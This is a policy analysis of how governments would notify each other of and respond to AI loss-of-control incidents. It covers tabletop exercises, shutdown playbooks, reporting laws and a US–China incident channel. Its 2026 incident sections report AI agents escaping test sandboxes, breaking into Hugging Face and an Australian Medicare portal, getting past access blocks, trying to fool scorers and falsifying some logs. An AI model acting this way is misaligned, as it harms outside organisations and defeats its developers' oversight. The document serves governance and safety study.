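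This is a good reason to build a channel early, but the players wanted it for more than reassurance. A line that only lets leaders deny hostile intent would not be enough to coordinate locking down networks. The people using the line would need authority over those networks, or quick access to someone who had it.

Players in one run noticed that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making the usual ways of reaching companies and allies unreliable. They asked for secure communications that did not depend on those systems. CATALINK's designers have a similar aim, but their line is for the leaders of nuclear-armed states. In the second turn, the government would also have to coordinate with private companies, international partners and civil society, which a hotline between leaders would not reach.

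Even as they sought China's cooperation, the players asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis while the United States was busy. An American government would therefore be asking China for help while warning it not to take advantage, even after learning that China had not ordered the attack. Beijing would presumably also fear that Washington might exploit the crisis. A prior understanding that neither side would use such an emergency to change the situation around Taiwan might ease the problem, although neither could be sure that the other would keep to it.

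Finally, the players wanted to fight back against the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. They asked for rules of engagement for such a threat. They also recognised that shutting down the affected machines would require help from the companies that build and operate them, including foreign ones, since many robots in the United States may be imported.

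### Exercises on nuclear command and criminal misuse

An earlier exercise concerned AI inside the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system itself. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports this study by the Institute for Security and Technology for the US State Department. The players advised a national leader in a crisis among four fictional countries. Over several rounds the game put AI deeper into the command system, starting with a first decision to integrate it and moving on to combined data streams, decision-support software and finally targeting. In some rounds a rival adopted similar systems, or somebody attacked the decision-support software.

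The players trusted human sources more than machine ones. They worried that an adversary might have corrupted the data, especially when leaders relied on a single system that merged several data streams. Some were willing to leave the AI running in a crisis to see how well it performed, but not to use its output. They fairly readily accepted a tool for reducing casualties but were much more divided over one that estimated the risk of escalation.

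This distrust would give a government some protection against a misaligned system that was feeding it false information, but it could also do harm. Wehsener and colleagues point out that policymakers who do not know how credible a system is may mistrust it when it is correct and trust it when it is wrong. If monitoring software correctly reported that a model had broken into an early-warning network, sceptical advisers might lose time looking for a human attacker. The study also suggests that the distrust may fade as officials become familiar with AI, so it is not a reliable safeguard.

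Participants proposed confidence-building measures during the exercise and the discussions around it. The study sorts them into limits on military uses of AI, shared standards, better crisis communications, and education and collaboration. Its appendix arranges them by how much effort and international collaboration they need. For communications, the scale runs from an ambassador messaging a counterpart on WhatsApp to a hotline connecting several heads of state. These scales help a government see where it could start, but they do not rank the measures by effectiveness.

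Two of the study's proposals for crisis communications would be more useful against a misaligned system than another telephone line. The first would set up emergency teams in several countries that could deal with each other directly in a crisis, perhaps by expanding the role of the national teams that already handle computer security incidents. The second would create an international body of forensic investigators to determine who was behind cyberattacks. The study describes this body as investigating attacks on AI systems. In the test case, an AI system carries out the attack, so investigators would need its developer's records, which a company or army might be unwilling to show to foreigners.

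The most recent exercises, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competing open-weight model appeared, which anyone could download and run. It had equal abilities and few safety constraints.

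The attackers in these exercises were people, so the exercises provide little evidence about how a misaligned system would behave. They provide more evidence about how the originating state's government might respond. In the game, the state had publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would have meant admitting its own failure and damaging a strategic asset. A real government in that position would have a reason beyond protecting secrets to keep quiet about an escaped model.

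The officials also had no reliable way to judge the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them, which might be biased. CNAS (2025) describes the same weakness in the United States, where a few companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI. It expects voluntary information-sharing to be insufficient.

Participants in Europe disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They found international negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun. They also had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they lost time debating whether they were in one. In the second turn, they faced a model that no single company could switch off. Escaped copies of a misaligned model would pose the same problem.

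### How much small games can establish

RAND's four runs of the exercise had 50 seats in total. Current or former US government principals filled seven, government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33, including 15 filled by junior analysts. Only the last run consisted entirely of current and former officials.

Four groups are also too few to show that nearly all groups would agree, even if RAND had drawn them at random from everyone who might advise a president. If only 47 per cent of groups held a view, all four in a random sample would still hold it about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

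The scenario also influenced the results. In the first turn, the government was already considering military options against states that might be involved, so confrontation was a choice from the start. In the second turn, RAND told the players who was responsible, which a real government might still not know after a week. Nobody played China, so the runs could not show whether Beijing would have answered a call or how it would have reacted to American forces on the move. The claim that the two policies are mutually exclusive therefore rests on American players' judgement about the Chinese government.

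Smith and colleagues present games only as a way to explore the structure of a problem that nobody yet understands well. They plan further runs that may, for example, let players attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether faster attribution changes what players recommend. Researchers could study confidence-building measures in a similar way. They could give half the groups a working channel to a team playing China and the other half none, then count how often each half chose to mobilise.

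Games are much better at exposing gaps. The players did not know which systems were most vulnerable, which of them the government could shut down, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They said the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the capabilities to carry it out. When experienced officials cannot say how they would take an obvious step, even one run of a game is strong evidence that someone needs to work it out.

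### Plans for regaining control

Several researchers have begun to write the plan that RAND's players lacked. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in current arrangements for detection, escalation and containment.

Detection currently relies on developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards, with little independent checking. Governments and developers do not agree on which warning signs matter most. Companies' safety frameworks also do not clearly specify when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ordinary cybersecurity tools are essential for containment but may not be enough, and containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

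Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, better tracking of computing resources, and regular drills for developers. They also suggest that governments consider requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. Most of these measures are domestic. International coordination is one of many recommendations, but the others would improve it, because a government that receives reports promptly has more information to share with a rival.

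Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, also offer practical tools for policymakers and distinguish degrees of loss of control. Gruetzemacher builds on that idea by matching the response to the severity of the incident, using three classes:

- Class 0 incidents need only local measures, at most the disruption of a single data centre.
- Class 1 incidents justify restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as shutting down groups of data centres or cutting parts of a network.
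- Class 2 incidents justify an emergency shutdown of infrastructure on a wide scale, including electricity, which could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

Under his rule of proportion, a government should use a class of measures only when the incident's damage is roughly as great as the damage those measures would do. Class 2 measures would therefore require extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level.

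The method also depends on whether the system is resisting. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs installed beforehand, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. They are easy to reset, and governments could introduce them now with fairly little political difficulty. Against a system that adapts to the response, he recommends increasingly severe steps, each with its own level of authorisation. Officials would keep each step in place until they confirmed the threat was gone.

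He borrows this series of steps from nuclear strategy, where each step sends a signal to an opponent, but uses it to keep the response proportionate. A rival government may still see the steps as signals. If the United States cut international network links and disabled its own data centres in stages, Chinese officials might recognise a pattern that their training associates with approaching war.

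The most extreme measures carry the greatest danger. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options against a system that has already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to act against the rogue system. He chose options that one country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice.

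None of the three options looks dependable. Vox, which interviewed Vermeer, explains that today's models already run across several data centres, and that a system trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to any other servers it could reach. Gruetzemacher cites Vermeer's finding that completely shutting down the world's networks would be particularly difficult. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), a press summary of the study, all three options are highly uncertain and could do catastrophic collateral damage.

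A country acting alone could also start the war that confidence-building measures are meant to prevent. The usual way to produce a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse is to explode a nuclear weapon above the atmosphere. Another nuclear power that had no warning might mistake the explosion for the start of an attack.

A hotline would be especially useful at this point, and the conditions for a successful message would be unusually easy to meet. The government taking the measure knows what it is about to do and wants its rival to know. The rival can prevent the worst harm by holding fire. It may also believe the explanation, at least if the measure is a shutdown that is plainly doing great damage to the sender's own economy. Advance notice of missile launches is a good precedent, because the sender also controls that event.

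Gruetzemacher expects more from preparation than from any of these emergency measures. This means keeping physical controls that software cannot override, such as a manual way to shut down a power station, and preparing society for shutdowns with reserves of food and medicine and backup power. Leaders who know the public can get through a shutdown are more likely to order one in time. RAND's players wanted similar preparations, including backups for finance, food and health care.

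### China's emergency planning

China has been preparing for AI emergencies too. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

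In September 2025, TC260, a Chinese standards committee, issued more detailed guidelines for how companies that offer generative AI should handle incidents at four levels of severity. The guidelines cover four phases: preparing for incidents, watching for warning signs, responding to incidents and repairing the damage. A separate TC260 framework lists loss of control as a risk and makes preventing it a principle of governance.

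These documents make cooperation more plausible because they show that Chinese officials already recognise the danger. The phases they set out are also similar to those in American guidance for computer security incidents. The two governments could exchange the outlines of their plans and name a contact for each phase without revealing anything about their models.

However, the plans may not work well against a misaligned system. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, with less on preventing catastrophes. They propose that developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so it belongs to the prevention stage. The proposal does not cover how officials in Beijing would stop a model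 that had already left a Chinese company's servers, or whom they would call if it had reached the United States.

Western rules have a similar limit. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU's voluntary code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Those reports go to the developer's regulators, and neither deadline requires a regulator to tell a foreign government. A system that copies itself could also spread widely within the day or two that developers have to report.

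### What the plans need from other states

The plans and the exercises agree on most of what a government would need. Confidence-building measures supply only part of it.

| Requirement | Does any confidence-building measure supply it? | What remains missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the system | Partly. An affected state can report an intrusion, and shared test results indicate what to look for | Monitoring of models and computing resources in each country |
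| Establishing origin and intent | Partly. A government can explain what it knows | Evidence that a rival can check |
| Authority to act | No | Domestic law, agreed thresholds and a named decision-maker |
| Isolating computers and networks | No, but notice can stop a rival from misreading the step | Technical means and the cooperation of companies |
| Removing the remaining copies | Barely. A detailed notice could list the known ones | A way to find the others and confirm that they are gone |
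| Resilient infrastructure | Very little. A secure hotline protects one channel, and human-control pledges can protect some weapons | Manual controls and backups for power, food, finance and health care |
| Help across borders | Partly. A channel can carry the request | A commitment to grant it |

The gaps are widest at the containment stage. Among the older agreements, the 1971 one requires a state to make a dangerous weapon harmless, but only its own. The proposed AI measures cover what governments should tell each other and how they should build and test their systems, but rarely what one government must do when another asks it to switch something off. Gruetzemacher's list of circuit breakers includes pre-negotiated protocols for disconnecting infrastructure across borders and for shutting systems down in several countries at once. These would go well beyond a normal confidence-building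 measure, because a government would be promising to harm its own economy at a rival's request.

His rule of proportion shows why such a promise would be necessary. The rule works when the same country suffers both the incident and the shutdown. But suppose closing a group of data centres would cost the originating state $2 billion and prevent $1 billion of damage at home and $10 billion in the affected state. The two countries together would gain $9 billion, but the originating state would lose $1 billion, so it would leave the data centres running if it counted only its own losses.

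The affected state could describe its losses over a hotline, but that alone would not change this calculation. It could threaten retaliation, which would bring back the risk of escalation, or offer to pay part of the cost. The two states could also promise each other, before any incident, to shut down dangerous systems. Agreement would be easiest then because neither would know whose model would escape.

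## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about notification

A promise to shut down a dangerous system helps only after someone has noticed that the system has escaped control and traced it to its developer. In 2026, models from at least four AI companies broke into other organisations' computers without being told to, during their developers' own work. Unlike treaties and exercises, these cases provide real dates for when a developer knew what its model had done and when it told anyone.

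### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could fetch software through a server called Artifactory, which had internet access.

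OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. It describes how agents exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory, reached the internet on 8 July and found Hugging Face users' login credentials already exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used these credentials to break into Hugging Face's production systems.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, the developer of the models involved, did. It cut off the intruder's access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's account. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that the company had recognised that an autonomous AI agent was at work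 but did not know which model powered it.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity inside the company's own network. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

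The two companies therefore solved the attribution problem by comparing evidence. In the test case, the originating and affected states would have to do the same, and the affected state would have to tell its rival which secrets the intruder had taken.

For a week after it stopped the attack, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose it was. Its chief executive said publicly on 21 July that he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. A government that had spent the same week looking for a culprit might have decided who was to blame before it heard the explanation.

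### Warnings inside the company

OpenAI had signs of trouble before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the server, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it.

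Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Some people in the company had the information, but it did not reach those who could have acted on it.

On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI restarted the tests the next day. Software companies have well-established practices for reporting flaws in each other's products, but OpenAI had no equivalent routine for an agent that had exploited such a flaw. It is only now adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan.

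### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, to look up figures on public medical spending. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent got round the block and reached files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

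Australia's own systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI found it in August, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis in *Συναγερμός στην Αυστραλία* (2026), during a wider review of its models' behaviour begun after the Hugging Face attack. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence service, five days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

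| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim discovers it | By 13 July | Not before OpenAI's notice |
| Developer discovers it | Alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | August |
| Developer tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 23 September by the prime minister |
| Time from intrusion to notice | 9 days | 84 days |

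Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese's complaint that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". He raised Australia's "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither Cyprus Mail nor Information Age mentions any notice from the US government, so an American company seems to have notified an Australian agency directly.

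OpenAI's delay after discovering the intrusion looks less unusual beside Services Australia's own record. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit which found that the agency had reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 71 per cent of those cases, it took at least 50 days to report the breach after learning of it. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found the intrusion. Organisations are often slow to report their own failures, and a treaty on AI incidents would have to work against that habit in both countries involved.

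The Medicare case is the real event closest to the test case because the agent crossed a border and entered a government's system without orders. But it was much easier to handle because Australia and the United States are allies, the portal held no sensitive data, and no military crisis was under way. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

It also posed no risk of escalation for 84 days, because the victim did not know about it and so had no reason to retaliate. An undetected intrusion can still do direct damage, but the risk of escalation begins when the affected state finds the traces itself. If China had discovered an American agent in a government portal in August, and then learned that the company already knew, it would have had good grounds to suspect a cover-up.

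### Other developers' breaches

The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three real companies during tests in May. Google was at least the fourth large developer in 2026 to admit that one of its models had entered real systems, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that month that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, so the public learned of the earliest case three to four months after it happened.

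The Insider doesn't say when Google, Anthropic or Meta told the victims, so we can't tell from these cases which company was quickest. The cases do make it less likely that one company's carelessness is the problem. They also show that such incidents often start in tests, which matters because companies are least used to treating their test systems as a danger to outsiders.

### How much time a reporting duty could save

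A developer cannot fulfil a duty to notify until it knows what has happened, and a government cannot pass on what a company has not reported. In the Hugging Face case, the alert came on 19 July, about eight days into the nine-day period before the notice. OpenAI told the victim within about a day of receiving the alert, so no legal deadline would have made much difference.

The Medicare delay can't be divided as precisely because the sources give only the month of discovery, August. If OpenAI found the intrusion on 1 August, it had been unaware for 44 days and then waited 40 days to give notice. If it found it on 31 August, it had been unaware for 74 days and then waited 10. The next table shows how long after 18 June the notice would have come under three possible deadlines if OpenAI had used all the time each allowed.

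| Time allowed after discovery | Found on 1 August | Found on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 45 days | 75 days |
| 72 hours | 47 days | 77 days |
| 15 days | 59 days | 89 days |
| What actually happened | 84 days | 84 days |

Even the strictest deadline would have left Australia uninformed for at least six weeks, and a 15-day deadline might have allowed OpenAI to send its notice later than it did. A company that detected the intrusion within a day would have told Australia by day 16, even if it took the full 15 days.

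Better detection therefore helps more than a shorter deadline. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already studied this incident closely, and a monitor may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before.

The event that triggers the duty to report matters too. If a developer had to report as soon as any of its staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission, OpenAI's duty would have begun around 26 May, about 23 days before the Medicare intrusion and 46 days before the Hugging Face intrusion. The report could not have named either victim, but it might have led someone outside the company to ask why the training runs were continuing.

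An early trigger produces many reports about behaviour that leads to nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to send early reports to a domestic technical body and notify foreign governments only about agents that had interacted with another country's systems.

Notices can also be delayed or lost within the government that receives them. Australia took five days to pass the message from one agency to another in peacetime, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch was similarly lost after it reached the Russian government.

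### Misalignment, misconfiguration or both

The relevance of these incidents to misaligned systems depends on why the agents acted. Fortune (2026) gave a mild early explanation in July, reporting that the models had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not even have regarded this as cheating.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

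Many of these agents had impossible tasks. To pass, an agent had to capture a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had broken into the target. The agents worked out within hours how to generate flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

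The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not make the check they feared, so the attack gained them nothing. Some had recognised that breaking into an outside company went beyond their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and weighed that doubt against the goal of finding a solution.

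Nobody had asked the agents to fool a scorer, so this was misalignment, and OpenAI also calls it that. It names four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It also found that some of this behaviour became more common during training because successful cheating earned rewards.

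Misconfiguration also played a large part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents shared one server and, until early July, one set of credentials for it. OpenAI reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the same kind of test runs with the settings of its commercial products.

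What happened in July is hard to blame entirely on bad settings. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed the shared credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the server. By 8 July agents had found new flaws and were back on the internet. Security flaws explain how the agents got out, but OpenAI should also ask why they kept trying after the repairs.

This was also not loss of control in the strict sense, because OpenAI received the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and began stopping the runs at 17:37, and the agents did not prevent it. The clean-up lasted until at least 29 July, when OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the model's family inside its own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had also found key material and code left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. Before declaring such an incident over, a government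 would need to look for what the system left behind as well as for copies of the model.

Press accounts that the agents falsified logs need some qualification. METR found successful falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small-scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the records its monitors see, and the agents were mostly trying to deceive automated scorers rather than people. Investigators could therefore still reconstruct what had happened. An agent with the same skill and a reason to mislead investigators would leave them much less evidence.

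Much less is known about the Medicare agent. Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which resembles the persistence OpenAI describes, but no independent group has published the agent's reasoning. The portal was also old and less well protected than the government's current data site. Politis cites an ABC report on public logs in which OpenAI agents seem to have coordinated attempts to get past Australian health bodies' defences, but nobody has confirmed a link to the Medicare intrusion.

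The METR report gives foreign governments the closest thing so far to evidence about an AI system's motives that does not rest on the developer's word. But it came 37 days after OpenAI had identified its own agents, and OpenAI cooperated with the investigation and kept the right to redact non-public information. The investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Someone looking only at Hugging Face's network would have seen stolen credentials and copied source code, the same signs that espionage leaves.

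Who gets a notice should not depend on whether an incident is classed as misalignment or misconfiguration. In early July OpenAI treated the agents' conduct as a security fault, fixed it and carried on. If companies had to report only "misaligned" behaviour, a company could in good faith fail to report such conduct for weeks. A duty based on what the system did, like the 1971 duty to report unexplained incidents, would avoid this problem.

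### Eight criteria for an international response

Not every AI incident needs the attention of foreign governments, so somebody has to decide which ones do. In Australia, for example, OpenAI's models also visited three health and crime statistics sites, and Marles said these visits looked entirely normal.

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, offer a method published in April, before most of the year's incidents came to light. They began with 27 possible considerations, taken from AI laws and from fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight. An official applies them in order:

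1. **Cause.** Did an AI system contribute to the event?
2. **Scope.** Does the event belong to an excluded field, such as military use?
3. **Immediate triggers.** Did a model give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, did somebody steal the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a dangerous model, or did a system evade its developer's control? Any of these leads to escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm.
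4. **Pattern.** Is the event one of a group that officials should assess together?
5. **Severity.** What kind of harm did it do, and how serious was it on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Could it cross borders in a way that one country cannot contain?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will lasting harm reach beyond the country affected?
8. **Near miss.** Did it expose a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries share?

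There are three possible results: an escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which provides information or support; or no action. Intent is deliberately left off the list. Gomez and colleagues point out that officials can rarely establish it in the first hours, and that the international health rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Like the nuclear agreements of 1971 and 1986, the method doesn't depend on intent, which makes it suitable for incidents involving a misaligned system.

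When applied to ten real incidents, the criteria led to escalation in five, an alert in two and no action in three. The escalated incidents included an espionage campaign by a China-linked group using Anthropic's Claude, and Russian influence operations that used generative AI.

The results are weakest for the incidents most relevant to the test case. The incident closest to loss of control involved a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. This incident led only to an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, which makes it hard to say whose control it had evaded. A case about Israeli military targeting software led to no action because it was outside the method's scope. The method would therefore stop at the second question in the military variant of the test case, unless governments chose to include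 military systems.

An alleged plot to use the poison ricin also led to no action, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Requiring confirmation is sensible for most crimes. But a state that finds an intruder in its networks may not know for days whether a person or a model is behind it, and the first criterion depends on the answer. Officials would need to treat a plausible suspicion of AI involvement as enough to continue.

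Other problems lie outside the criteria. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, explain that the developer who first sees a risk usually cannot see the harm it later causes. Almost exactly this happened in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI had the agents' messages but did not connect them to a victim, while Hugging Face saw the damage but did not know its source. Gomez and colleagues add that developers, who see the early signs, have the least reason to report them. The Russian influence operations left no sign in any developer's systems, so even full sharing between companies would not have revealed them.

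The method also leaves out how long detection takes, on the grounds that this depends on the monitoring, not the incident. It does not specify which institution would receive an escalation or what that institution could order. Ten cases are a small sample, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

### The Medicare case under the criteria

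On the published facts, the Medicare intrusion passes the first two criteria easily. An AI agent caused it, and the system was civilian.

The third is harder to apply, because the phrase "evaded the control of its frontier developer" has at least two readings. It could mean that the developer could not stop the agent, which was not the case here, since the agent was running on OpenAI's systems and the company could have ended the run at any time. It could also mean that the agent acted against its developer's intentions without the developer noticing, which did happen. Under that reading, Australia's case would have called for an immediate international response over some file names. The first, narrower reading seems better for escalation, although it would also exclude an agent that did much greater damage without its developer noticing.

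The fourth criterion could make the Medicare intrusion more serious. By the time OpenAI found it, the company knew that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Together, the two incidents suggested that its agents had a recurring tendency to get round obstacles, and the breaches at Anthropic and Google suggested that other developers' agents shared it.

Severity was low, the agent was not spreading, and disclosing aggregate statistics did little lasting harm. Only the eighth criterion fits well, because the intrusion exposed a weakness that other governments' websites probably share. An alert is the most defensible result.

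An alert would have been a proportionate way to get other governments to search their own logs without setting off a crisis. But no one could have applied the criteria before August, because no one knew until then that there was an incident to assess.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now govern when the developers of the most capable models must report, or soon will.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
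|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
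| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |

All these deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or establishes that one has occurred. A company can therefore avoid them by not checking its test systems for incidents, unless another rule requires it to check.

The laws' reporting thresholds limit notification more than their deadlines do. California counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and New York's act largely follows California's definitions. The European definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. An agent that reads file names on a foreign government's server probably meets none of these conditions, so OpenAI could have kept silent about the Medicare incident for longer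 without breaking Californian or European law.

California does have one category that requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, since the agents tried to disguise how they had obtained their flags, but a company could argue that they were deceiving a scorer and not its staff. The general problem behind such disputes, according to Gomez and colleagues, is that laws often require confirmed harm when the developer can see only the risk.

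None of the three rules requires anyone to tell a foreign government outside the EU. Inside the EU, a report to the AI Office can reach national authorities in other member states. California may forward a report to the federal government, but the state law does not oblige the federal government to act on it. Australia learned of the intrusion because OpenAI chose to tell the agency concerned.

A company may hesitate to do the same when the victim is a Chinese ministry. It would be admitting an intrusion to a rival of the US government, perhaps before US officials knew about it, and its lawyers might well advise it to say nothing until Washington agreed. If Washington took several weeks to decide, Beijing might find the agent on its own. The domestic reporting rules that Triolo considers necessary would solve this problem only if they covered any unauthorised entry into a foreign system,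 whatever the damage, and if the government that received the report had promised to pass it on.

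## The US–China incident channel and the proposals to define it

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to build a channel that either government could use to report an AI incident to the other, but neither promised to report any. The published agreement is three sentences long, and the two governments still had to negotiate almost everything that would make the channel useful against a misaligned system.

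### From Beijing to New York

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the time, American officials talked mostly about misuse. Elmgren and Koh write that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks.

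Trade negotiators have handled the channel from the start. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade official Jamieson Greer met a Chinese team under Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had suggested that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported in *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ які загрожують нацбезпеці* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes candid and constructive exchanges during consultations on economic and trade issues.

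### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published its account of Xi's state visit on 25 September in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese account a day later in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items. China's State Council, its cabinet, used the same wording on AI as the ministry, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints that wording beside the American text.

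| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Its subject | Views on the risks and benefits of SI | Views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | Both "agreed to establish" one for SI incidents | Both "agree to establish" one for AI incidents |

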